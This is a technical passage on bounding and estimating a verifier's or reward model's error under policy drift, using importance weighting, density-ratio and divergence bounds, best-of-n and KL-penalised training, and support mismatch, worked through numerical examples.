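Which bound is tightest depends on the verifier's accuracy. With the example's drift and the original form of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the total variation bound is tightest when the source error is above about 4.0%, the largest-ratio bound is tightest when it is below 2.9%, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tightest between those values. The total variation bound is at least 0.30 here, even if the source error is zero.

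This makes it worthwhile to bound false acceptances separately. They make up only 2.0% of the source policy's outputs, so the largest-ratio bound limits them to 20% of the target policy's outputs, compared with 32% from total variation and 24% from Cauchy–Schwarz. The true figure is 12.2%. The team can also observe without labels that the verifier accepts 78.0% of the target policy's outputs, so at most 0.20 / 0.78 = 26% of the accepted solutions are wrong. The true share is 15.6%.

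The largest-ratio and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds belong to one family. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) derives a more general bound from Hölder's inequality, which for a verifier's errors becomes

ε_T ≤ (E_S[w^α])^(1/α) · ε_S^(1 − 1/α), for any α above 1

Setting α = 2 gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and letting α go to infinity gives the largest-ratio bound. The best choice in the example, α ≈ 2.4, gives 0.383, only slightly better than 0.394. The first factor is a function of the *Rényi divergence* of order α. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses this divergence to extend guarantees for several training sources to arbitrary target distributions.

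Drawing the verifier's training outputs from several sources can limit the density ratio w. If a share c of those outputs came from the target policy, the source distribution gives every output at least c times its target probability, so w is at most 1/c. With 10% of the data from the target policy, w is at most 10, even for very long solutions.

Without such a mixture, long solutions make all three bounds useless. If the drift is 10 nats and the log ratios are normally distributed, the total variation is about 0.97. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is then informative only if the source error is below one in 485 million, and the largest-ratio bound requires an even smaller source error. The verifier may still be as accurate on the new policy as before, but we cannot establish this from the old labels and the amount of drift.

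### Estimating the target error from old labels

A team that has both a label and a ratio for each old output can estimate the target error directly. The *importance-weighted* estimate is

ε̂_T = (1/n) · Σ w_i · e_i

It is correct on average, and its variance is

Var(ε̂_T) = (E_S[w² · e] − ε_T²) / n = (E_T[w · e] − ε_T²) / n

The second form shows that an error adds to the variance in proportion to both its density ratio and how often the new policy produces it. In the example, E_T[w · e] is 1.252, and subtle mistakes account for 1.2 of it. With 1,000 old labels, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval around the true value runs from 9.5% to 23.3%. This is still much more informative than an upper bound of 35.4%.

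However, an estimate from 1,000 fresh labels from the target policy would have a standard error of only 1.2 points. The old labels estimate the verifier's error about as precisely as 112 fresh ones would, far fewer than the effective sample size of 348. The two numbers differ because the effective sample size depends only on the weights, and here the verifier makes most of its mistakes where the weights are largest. Dividing by Σw instead of n lowers the standard error to about 3.0 points, which makes the old labels equivalent to about 149 fresh ones.

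False acceptances are also harder to estimate than the average error, because they are rare. For the probability of a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis restrict the target distribution in the KL divergence to that event. For false acceptances in the example, this raises the KL divergence from 0.45 to 4.3 nats, and the sample size needed for a reasonable relative error from about 2 to about 77. These sample sizes indicate only scale, and a precise estimate needs many more samples.

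Teams sometimes shrink the large weights to make an estimate more stable. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) does this for policy training by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, and notes that the result corresponds to a policy partway between the old and new ones. In the example, a power of ½ raises the effective sample size from 348 to 811, but the error estimate then converges to 8.9%, roughly half the true 16.4%. Both changes occur because the estimate now describes a policy that has drifted less.

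The reliability of a weighted estimate is hard to judge from the old outputs alone. The usual check calculates the variance from the same sample, so if the sample contains no outputs with large ratios, the calculated variance is small and the estimate looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any chosen tolerance, an estimate will probably pass this check by some fixed sample size, however different the two distributions are. In their coin-toss example, the calculated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even when the estimate was far from the truth.

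Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if this share is below a threshold such as 1%. The four-kinds example with 1,000 labels is at that threshold, since the largest weight is 10 and the weights sum to about 1,000. This check can fail too. They describe a target that puts half its probability on a single output out of N, all of which are equally likely under the source. Until the sample includes that output, all the weights are equal and the check doesn't reveal the problem.

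In this case, a team with exact ratios would notice that the weights average ½ instead of 1. The problem is much harder to notice if the missing output has only 1% of the target's probability, because the weights then average 0.99. Statisticians often can't sample from their target distribution, but a team with a new policy can generate outputs and see which ones have large ratios.

### A bound for reward models and verifier scores

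Many verifiers and reward models give a score instead of a verdict. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, by Tang, Chen and He (February 2026), contains a lemma for this case. Let r̂ be the learned score and r* the true one, both between 0 and 1. Then

|E_T[r̂] − E_T[r*]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_S[(r̂ − r*)²])

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to w and the score error. The lemma assumes that the source distribution gives nonzero probability to everything the target policy can produce, that χ² is finite, and that the squared error on the training distribution is bounded. Requiring χ² to be finite is a weak condition, since a value of 485 million satisfies it but makes the bound useless. The squared error is hard to measure for a reward model, because pairwise preferences do not give the true score, but it is easier to measure for a verifier with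 correctness labels.

The lemma bounds the error in the *average* score, which can be much smaller than the verifier's error rate. In the example, the verifier accepts 78% of the target policy's solutions and 70% are correct, so the averages differ by 8 points, well within the bound of 39.4 points. The verifier is wrong on 16.4% of solutions, but false rejections partly offset false acceptances in the average. A small gap between average score and average correctness therefore doesn't show that the verifier can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

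When both the problems and the policy have changed, a second lemma splits the drift factor √(1 + χ²) into two parts:

√(1 + χ²) ≤ C_prompt · C_policy

C_prompt is the square root of the second moment of the ratio between the new and old frequencies of each problem. C_policy is the same quantity for the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, taken on the problem where that quantity is largest. Suppose half the training problems were hard and 80% of the new ones are. The ratios are 1.6 for hard problems and 0.4 for easy ones, so C_prompt is √1.36 = 1.17. If the policy ratio's second moment is 2.87 on every problem, C_policy is 1.69, and the change in problems raises the bound from 0.394 to 0.459.

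The split helps a team decide whether to collect labels on different problems or on different solutions. But it can exaggerate the total drift, because one unusual problem can determine C_policy. If the second moment is 100 on 1% of problems and 2 on the rest, and the mix of problems hasn't changed, the overall factor is √2.98 = 1.7, but C_policy is 10. Averaging the ratios over all problems is better for the bound.

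### Best-of-n selection

For some kinds of drift, a team can calculate the ratio from the procedure that caused it, without comparing two models token by token. Best-of-n selection is one of these. Rank the source policy's outputs for a problem by verifier score, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given output. If no two outputs have the same score, all n samples fall at or below rank u with probability uⁿ, so the density ratio of the selected output is the derivative

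w = n · uⁿ⁻¹

The largest ratio is n, at the top of the ranking. The second moment is the integral of n² · u²ⁿ⁻² from 0 to 1, or n² / (2n − 1), and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. None of these quantities depends on the length of the solutions, so this drift is far milder than the 10 nats above.

The last column below assumes that 1% of the source policy's outputs are false acceptances that score higher than all other outputs. The selected output is then wrong whenever the n samples include at least one of these false acceptances, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

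| n | Largest ratio | Second moment | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | False acceptances among selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 16 | 8.3 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 3.62 | 0.95 | 63.4% |

At n = 16 the largest-ratio bound is 16 × 1% = 16%, just above the actual 14.9%. It is tighter here than in the four-kinds example because all of the verifier's mistakes have ratios close to the maximum, whereas most of the mistakes in that example had ratios far below it. At n = 100 the largest-ratio bound is 100%, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound of 71%. If the false acceptances were spread evenly through the ranking, they would stay at 1% for any n. So the amount of drift alone does not determine how much the verifier's error grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier work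 on best-of-n, which connected reward to KL divergence but did not guarantee performance when the reward model is wrong.

The formulas change slightly for real language models because their outputs are discrete. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n selects output y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a sample scores at most as high as y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Dividing by y's original probability, F(y) − F⁻(y), gives a ratio that is still at most n. They also proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability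 of the most likely output is far below 1, which usually holds for long solutions but can fail badly for short answers.

Ties between scores also reduce the drift. Suppose the verifier only accepts or rejects, and the user picks at random among the accepted samples. If the verifier accepts a share a of the source policy's outputs, the ratio cannot exceed 1/a for any n. In the four-kinds example a is 0.566, so the ratio stays below 1.77, and at most about 3.5% of the accepted solutions that the user picks are wrong, even with 100 samples. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, replaced the requirement of distinct scores with a weaker condition that covers random tie-breaking. Under that condition, the formulas for KL divergence, χ² and total variation are upper bounds.

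### Training with a KL penalty

Developers often train a policy to maximise the verifier's score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues also give. If the reference policy is the source policy and r is the verifier's score, then

w = e^(r/β) / E_S[e^(r/β)]

With scores between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most e^(1/β) and the denominator is at least 1, so the largest ratio is e^(1/β). This is 7.4 for β = 0.5, 148 for β = 0.2 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. (Mroueh writes the penalty as 1/β, so with his notation the limit is e^β.)

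If the same 1% of false acceptances score 1 and all other outputs score 0, the false acceptances make up 6.9% of outputs under the optimal policy for β = 0.5, 60% for β = 0.2 and 99.6% for β = 0.1. If the other outputs score 0.5 instead, the share for β = 0.2 falls from 60% to 11%, because only differences between scores affect the result. A penalty that looks safe for one verifier may therefore be too weak for another whose scores are further apart.

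A policy in real training may not reach this optimum, and its largest ratio can then exceed e^(1/β). But there is a weaker guarantee that its KL divergence is at most 1/β, provided it does at least as well on the penalised objective as the policy it started from. In that case, β times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in average score, which is at most 1. With β = 0.1, the KL divergence can be as high as 10 nats, and a weighted estimate then needs tens of thousands of old labels.

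## Finding outputs the training data never covered

A density ratio only reweights existing labels, so it cannot supply a label for an output that the source policy never produced. A policy's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. *Support mismatch* occurs when the target policy produces outputs to which the source policy gave no probability, or too little for them to appear in the training data.

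### A fifth kind of solution

Suppose the target policy has learned a technique that the source policy never used, and call solutions that use it kind E. The verifier's error rates on the other four kinds are unchanged.

| Kind of solution | Share, source policy | Share, target policy | Density ratio | Contribution to target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine and correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
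| B: plainly wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| C: subtly wrong | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 9.0% |
| D: correct by an unusual method | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 3.0% |
| E: new technique | 0 | 0.05 | undefined | 0% to 5.0% |

The first four kinds contribute 13.4%, so the target error is between 13.4% and 18.4%. With a million more labels from the source policy, we could estimate the first four rows precisely, but the last row would stay the same.

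Retraining on the old labels doesn't help either. The old data contain no outputs of kind E, so they would be the same if every label on E were reversed. Any verifier trained on them has error rates on E that add up to 100% across the two labelings, so under at least one labeling it is wrong on at least half of E.

Statistics computed on the old outputs can look better than before. The effective sample size of 1,000 labels rises from 348 to 452, because kind C now has a smaller ratio and kind E is absent from the calculation. Dividing the weighted errors by the sum of the weights gives an estimate of 14.1%, which is right only if the verifier does as well on E as on everything else. The weights average 0.95 instead of 1, and this gap, which equals E's share, is a warning sign. But with 1,000 old outputs the standard error of that average is 0.033, so a gap of 0.05 could be chance. A sample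 of 1,000 outputs from the new policy contains about 50 of kind E. If the team can recognise them, it can estimate their share with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

### Formal and practical support

Because of the softmax, the old policy formally covers every text, and Ackermann and colleagues rely on this to justify weighting. Their own error bound shows how little it guarantees. Let W be the largest weight, N the number of labelled pairs and C the largest possible loss on one pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's loss on the new policy exceeds the best achievable loss in its class by at most

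4 · W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ))

where R_N measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random labels. Even if R_N were zero, the bound would be informative only if the second term were below C, which at 95% confidence requires more than about 7.4 · W² labelled pairs. That is 740 pairs for W = 10. If the old policy writes some kind of response once in 100,000 samples and the new policy writes it 1% of the time, W is at least 1,000 for a single response and 1,000,000 for a pair of them. The bound then needs over 7 trillion pairs. The softmax ensures that W is finite, which is all the theorem formally requires, but not that it is small enough to be useful. (In their experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014.)

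The example shows the same thing on a smaller scale if kind E has a source probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 0, which makes its ratio 5,000, and the verifier is wrong on all of it. A set of 1,000 old labels has a 99% chance of containing no E, and the weighted estimate is then centred on 13.4%. In most of the remaining cases the set contains exactly one E, and the estimate exceeds 500%. The estimates average out to the correct 18.4%, but no individual estimate is useful.

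Top-p sampling can also give tokens a probability of exactly zero, as can top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. For example, a verifier's training data might be generated with top-p sampling, and new solutions then sampled from the same network without it. If each new token has an independent 1% chance of being one that top-p would have discarded, 99.3% of 500-token solutions contain at least one such token. Top-p sampling could not have produced those solutions, so the ratio of their new probability to their old one is infinite, even though the network hasn't changed.

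Most of these solutions probably differ from the old ones only by an odd choice of word, which a verifier should be able to handle, so exact coverage can also be too strict a test. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, note that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the old and new samples. Any pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. The assumption may therefore hold for a verifier of complete solutions without constraining the labels of the outputs the team has.

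Overlap is generally rare when outputs are long. If no ratio exceeds W, the KL divergence is at most log W, however long the solutions are. For W = 10, this limit is 2.3 nats, which averages 0.0046 nats per token over 500 tokens and 0.00046 over 5,000. So with a fixed limit on the ratio, the two policies' token distributions must be almost identical on average, and even closer for longer solutions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a lack of coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, and importance weighting as inapplicable to them.

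### Labelling rules that the old data cannot tell apart

Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a cleverer algorithm could get around this. Their learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target, and may use them however it likes. They considered three assumptions:

- covariate shift holds
- the two distributions are close, meaning that they give nearly the same probability to any set of inputs on which two classifiers in the class disagree
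- the best joint error λ is small, so some single classifier in the class does well on both distributions

Earlier work showed that learning is possible when the training and target distributions are close and λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

A set of 100 possible outputs, numbered along a line, is enough to reproduce their construction for closeness without a small λ. Each verifier in the class accepts everything below some cut-off and rejects the rest. The source policy produces only odd-numbered outputs, all equally likely and all incorrect. The target policy produces only even-numbered outputs, all equally likely and all correct. Any two verifiers with different cut-offs disagree on an interval, and no interval's probability differs by more than 2 percentage points between the policies, so the policies are close. Covariate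 shift holds trivially because the policies share no outputs. But a verifier that rejects everything is right on every source output and wrong on every target output.

If the even-numbered outputs are instead all incorrect, the learner sees the same data, but rejecting everything is now right. Whatever the learner does, its errors in the two cases add up to 100%. By the general theorem, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule gives the learner an error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

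A small λ is not enough when the source and target distributions are not close. Suppose the source policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are correct except those between 0.85 and 0.95. The target policy's outputs all lie above 0.95, interspersed with the source policy's outputs but never identical to them. If the target's outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts everything has a source error of 10% and a target error of 0. If they are incorrect, a verifier that rejects everything above 0.85 has a source error of 5% and a target error of 0. λ is therefore small in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

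Ordinary training picks the cut-off at 0.85, which gives the lowest available source error, 5%. Reweighting the old outputs to resemble the new ones puts all the weight on the region above 0.95, where the old outputs are correct, so the reweighted verifier accepts everything. Reweighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the new outputs are correct, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are incorrect.

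These examples use zero probabilities, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that very small positive ones would make no difference, so the softmax argument does not solve the problem.

Real policies don't alternate along a line in this way, and the theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show that a typical verifier fails on new outputs. But a guarantee, according to the theorems, needs a further assumption about how new outputs relate to old ones, and we can't test that assumption with the old labels.

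### Bounded ratios that the learner does not know

Suppose coverage is good, and the source policy produces every output at least half as often as the target policy does. No ratio exceeds 2. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that learning can still require an enormous amount of data. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. For any finite set X of possible inputs there is a very simple class of classifiers (its VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, is 1) with the following property. Even if the learner knows that some member of the class is perfect on the target, no algorithm can reach error ε with failure probability δ on every such problem if the labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

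√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

For ε = δ = 0.1 and a trillion possible solutions, the bound is about 775,000. The number of possible solutions grows exponentially with length, so the bound soon exceeds the number of samples a team could collect. The same kind of square root appears in the birthday problem. Two samples much smaller than √|X|, drawn uniformly from X, probably have no element in common, in which case it is hard to tell from them which old outputs the new policy favours.

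The theorem assumes that the learner has to infer the ratios from samples. A team with both policies can compute them instead, and when the ratios are exact and never exceed 2, the weighted error is easy to estimate for any verifier in a simple class. The theorem matters when the ratios are unavailable, for example because people wrote the old solutions or the team has deleted the old policy. Even then, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled target outputs, with only an ordinary number of source labels. A team needs only computation to generate unlabelled outputs, but it could not generate 10⁴⁰ of them.

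The difficulty also disappears if the class contains a perfect verifier for the *source*. Ben-David points out that with ratios of at most 2, a verifier that learns the source to within an error of 1% has a target error of at most 2%, without any target data. This follows from the largest-ratio bound, which is of limited use if the source error cannot be reduced below some level, as happens when labels are noisy or the class is misspecified.

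### What similarity between outputs can buy

If similar outputs tend to have the same label, the label of a source output is informative about target outputs near it. The source policy then needs to produce enough outputs near each target output, which is a much weaker requirement than producing the same outputs.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a *transfer exponent*, γ. Take a ball of radius r around any output that the target policy produces, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. The exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant c > 0 satisfies

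P_S(ball) ≥ c · r^γ · P_T(ball)

for every such ball. If the density ratio is bounded, γ = 0. If γ is positive, the source policy's coverage is allowed to thin out as the ball shrinks, and a larger γ allows it to thin out faster. If some target output has a neighbourhood that the source policy never enters, γ is infinite.

They proved that n_S source labels are worth about

n_S^(d₀ / (d₀ + γ/α)), where d₀ = 2 + d/α

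target labels, up to constant factors and under regularity conditions on the target distribution. Here d is the dimension of the target outputs and α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the probability of a correct label varies with distance. The lower bound holds for every learner, including one that knows both distributions exactly, so computing the policies' log-probabilities cannot beat it. A plain nearest-neighbour vote achieves the matching upper bound.

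For 100,000 old labels, with d = 4 and α = 1:

| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent number of new labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | about 5,600 |
| 6 | about 320 |
| infinite | about 1 |

The exponent γ can be small even when every density ratio is useless. Suppose the source outputs vary in six dimensions and the target outputs are confined to a four-dimensional slice of that space. The slice has zero probability under the source, so the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. But γ is only 2, because many source outputs lie close to the slice. In the opposite direction, from the slice to the full space, γ is infinite. This suggests it is better to train a verifier on a varied policy and use it on a narrower one than the reverse, so a team might sample its training solutions at a higher temperature or from several models.

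All of this depends on a distance under which similar outputs have similar labels. Distance between texts fails because changing one minus sign can make a correct derivation incorrect. A distance that placed those two derivations far apart would already have to reflect whether the algebra is right, which is most of the verifier's job. Ben-David describes a weaker condition, *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, which requires only that the boundaries between correct and incorrect outputs run through regions where few outputs fall. But subtle mistakes resemble correct solutions, which makes them dangerous to a verifier and likely to break this condition too.

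Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is weak. For a nearest-neighbour rule in d dimensions, the part of Ben-David's error bound that depends on the number of labels m is proportional to W · m^(−1/(d+1)), where W is now the largest ratio of target to source probability over regions instead of single outputs. When d = 4, increasing W from 1 to 10 requires 10⁵ times as many labels to keep this part of the bound the same.

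### What pretraining may add

None of these theorems models a verifier built from a pretrained language model. Their learners have only the old labels, the new outputs and the theorem's assumptions. A verifier's pretraining data may include thousands of proofs that use the technique in kind E, and it may judge such proofs well even though none appeared in its verifier training. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which leave open both that all the new outputs are correct and that all of them are incorrect. Someone who knows mathematics can often rule out one of these possibilities. In effect, pretraining supplies the missing assumption, but the old labels cannot show whether that assumption is right.

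A hold-out experiment can give some evidence. The team removes one kind of solution from the training data, such as everything that uses induction, trains the verifier on the rest, and tests it on the kind it removed. Repeating the experiment with a verifier of the same design but no pretraining would show how much of the result comes from pretraining. If the pretrained verifier's error on held-out kinds were typically 8%, a reasonable guess for kind E's contribution would be 0.05 × 8% = 0.4 points, well below the worst case of 5 points. It would still be a guess, because the team can only hold out kinds it has thought of.

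Zhou and colleagues found that general language models had much more trouble with mistakes from strong generators than with mistakes from weak ones. The models had not been trained to verify outputs from the generators they judged, so they relied on their general training. General knowledge may therefore help least with the mistakes of a policy that has improved.

Labeling solutions of the new kind, E, can bound the verifier's error on them with far fewer labels than theory would suggest. If the verifier correctly judges 60 randomly chosen solutions of kind E, its error rate on E is below 5% with 95% confidence. Since E makes up 5% of the new policy's samples, it then adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the target error instead of 5, and finding 60 such solutions takes about 1,200 samples.

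### Flagging uncovered outputs and adding them to the bound

A team that has both policies can start by sampling from the new one and scoring each output under both, with the old policy's original sampling settings. A low probability under the old policy is not enough to flag an output, since every long solution has a tiny probability under any policy. The ratio is a better guide. Choose a cap τ and flag every output whose ratio exceeds it, including those where the ratio is infinite. Then

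E_S[w · e, counting only w ≤ τ] ≤ ε_T ≤ E_S[w · e, counting only w ≤ τ] + P_T(w > τ)

We can estimate the term on the left from the old labels. The last term is the share of outputs that are flagged, which we can measure without labels. Adding it covers the case where the verifier is wrong on every flagged output.

In the example, setting the cap τ to 8 flags only kind E and gives a range of 13.4% to 18.4%. Using 1,000 old labels gives each end of the range a standard error of about 2.7 points. Lowering τ to 2 also flags kind C, which widens the range to 4.4%–24.4% but reduces the standard error to 0.7 points. A low cap therefore reduces random error but widens the range, and readers can at least see the wider range in the report.

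This works for short outputs or slight drift. At the 10 nats of drift considered earlier, with normally distributed log ratios, a cap of 100 flags 89% of the new policy's outputs and a cap of 1,000 still flags 76%. The team then needs a looser definition of coverage, based either on kinds of output or on each output's neighbours.

Kpotufe and Martinet use a neighbour rule to decide which target points need labels, and the same rule can flag new outputs that the training data covers poorly. For each new output, the rule finds the 2k nearest neighbours among the old and new outputs combined. If fewer than k of them have labels, the output is poorly covered. With k = 10, for example, a new output passes if at least 10 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled old outputs. The old outputs should far outnumber the new ones, because with similar numbers of each, many new outputs would fail by chance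 even without drift.

Neighbour rules and hand-made categories both replace the exact ratio with the assumption that the verifier does equally well on similar outputs. Both can also miss outputs that the training data never covered. For example, if the representation used to measure distance places a new technique next to routine solutions, a neighbour rule will treat it as covered. This makes both the flagged share and the upper end of the range too low. It helps to have someone read a few dozen unflagged outputs to check whether any are new in a way the distance ignores.

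The team should report the flagged share with its own margin of error. If 50 of 1,000 new outputs are flagged, the true share could be a little over 6%, and if none are, it could still be 0.3%. Kpotufe and Martinet's theory handles uncovered outputs similarly, by adding a term to its error rates when the supports don't overlap.

The team can also see the verifier's verdicts on the flagged outputs without labels, and these show which type of error is possible. If the verifier accepts every solution of kind E, between 11.5% and 17.8% of all accepted solutions are wrong. If the team discards kind E instead, 12.3% of accepted solutions are wrong, regardless of the error rate on E. Discarding them loses 5% of the new policy's outputs, possibly including its best ones. Some learners are designed to abstain in this way and have their own guarantees. Discarding is a sensible default for a user who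 only needs some correct solutions, but a poor one for training the policy, which would then never earn a reward for a technique missing from the verifier's training data.

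## Using domain-divergence bounds and matching representations

Density ratios reflect every difference between two policies, even those that don't affect the verifier. If a new policy starts each solution by restating the problem at length, the ratios for whole solutions may become useless even though the verifier's verdicts stay the same. A *domain-divergence bound* reflects only the differences that could affect verifiers of a given design. It also remains valid when the new policy produces outputs that the old one never did. However, it contains a term that a team can't calculate without labels from the new policy.

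### The bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved the standard version in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be a class of verifiers, such as all the accept-or-reject rules that a linear layer could compute from a fixed numerical representation of a solution. For two verifiers h and h′ in the class, let ε_S(h, h′) be the probability that they disagree about an output of the source policy, and let ε_T(h, h′) be the same for the target policy. The *HΔH-divergence* is twice the largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of verifiers in the class:

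d_HΔH = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

The symbol Δ denotes the symmetric difference of two sets, here the set of outputs that one verifier accepts and the other rejects.

Now let h* be the verifier in the class with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the best joint error, λ. For every verifier h in the class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH + λ

The proof has four steps:

1. If h is wrong about an output, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
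2. Both verifiers belong to H, so their disagreement rate changes by at most half the divergence between the policies. So ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ · d_HΔH.
3. If h and h* disagree about an output, one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
4. Combining these gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

The proof never assumes covariate shift, so a change in the labelling rule affects the bound only through λ.

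As before, the team estimates ε_S(h) from labelled outputs of the old policy. The half-divergence term measures how much the drift could change the verifier's error relative to h*, and depends only on unlabelled outputs. A small λ means some verifier in the class judges both policies' outputs well, although the team may not know which one.

### Richer and poorer classes of verifier

In the example with four kinds of solution, suppose the class contains every rule that accepts some kinds and rejects the others. Two of these rules disagree on exactly the kinds that have become more common (A, C and D), so the half-divergence equals the total variation, 0.30. The class also contains the perfect rule, which accepts A and D, so λ = 0. The verifier with 5.4% source error therefore has a target error of at most 0.054 + 0.30 = 35.4%. (Its error rates within each kind are fractions, so we treat it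 as a random choice among the rules, and the bound holds for the average.) The divergence bound doesn't improve on the total variation bound here, since both give the same figure.

Now suppose the rules in the class can depend only on whether a solution "looks right" (A or C) or "looks odd" (B or D). The best rule for the source policy accepts solutions that look right. This rule is wrong on C and D, which make up 10% of the source policy's outputs and 30% of the target policy's. No other rule in the class has a smaller sum of the two error rates, so λ = 0.40. The share of solutions that look right rises from 52% to 80%, so the half-divergence is 0.28.

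| What the class can distinguish | Half-divergence | λ | Lowest source error | Bound for that rule | Its actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accept all or reject all) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| "Looks right" from "looks odd" | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| All four kinds | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The divergence grows and λ shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom. This always happens when the class grows, because a larger class has more pairs of rules that might disagree differently on the two policies and more candidates for h*. A team can make the divergence as small as it likes by ignoring more of each solution, but the bound then becomes uninformative because λ, which the team can't observe, is large.

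### Estimating the divergence by telling old outputs from new ones

A simple experiment gives an estimate of the drift term. The team collects outputs from both policies, labels each with the policy that wrote it, and trains a classifier to predict that label. It needs no correctness labels. If the classifier calls a share a of the old outputs "new" and a share b of the new outputs "new", its average error on equal numbers of each is ε = (a + 1 − b)/2, so

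b − a = 1 − 2ε

A related quantity, the *H-divergence*, is twice the maximum of b − a over all classifiers in H. It compares how often single verifiers accept each policy's outputs instead of how often pairs disagree. In *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) keep the factor of 2, use 2(1 − 2ε), and call it the *proxy A-distance*. They train the classifier on one part of the data and measure ε on the rest.

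With all four kinds visible, the best classifier labels B old and everything else new. It misclassifies 60% of the old outputs and 10% of the new ones, which gives ε = 0.35 and a half-divergence of 0.30. A test on 500 outputs from each policy would estimate the half-divergence with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

This estimate can be too low because training may not find the best classifier, or because the H-divergence may be smaller than the HΔH-divergence that the bound requires. Suppose each verifier in H uses a single cut-off on solution length. All the old solutions have between 250 and 750 tokens, while half of the new ones are shorter than 250 tokens and half are longer than 750. The best single cut-off misclassifies half of the new solutions, so ε = 0.25 and the estimated half-divergence is 0.5. But two verifiers with cut-offs at 250 and 750 disagree on every old solution and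 no new one, so the true half-divergence is 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only a lower bound on the quantity they need. They used it because finding a valid upper bound is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

The domain classifier must also be at least as expressive as the verifier. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two samples mixed together in the plane. A linear classifier can't separate them, so the estimated divergence is near zero, but a nonlinear classifier separates them fairly well. A team that fine-tunes a whole language model as its verifier but measures drift with a linear classifier on word counts will probably underestimate the divergence by a lot.

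A divergence estimate may be close to its maximum if it uses a classifier as powerful as the verifier. At the 10 nats of drift considered earlier, the total variation was 0.97, so the best possible classifier would misidentify the policy that wrote an output only 1.5% of the time. A team with both policies can build this classifier by comparing log-probabilities. The divergence bound is therefore most likely to improve on total variation when the verifier is a small trained layer on a fixed representation.

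Even then, a guarantee that covers sampling error needs a huge number of outputs. The theorem adds a term for m unlabelled outputs from each policy,

4 · √((2d · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where d is the VC dimension of the class and δ is the permitted probability of failure. A linear verifier on a representation with 2,048 numbers has d = 2,049. With 10,000 outputs from each policy, this term alone is about 8, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 127 million. The 500 outputs in the test above were enough only because they measured the error of one classifier, whereas the theorem has to cover every pair of verifiers at once.

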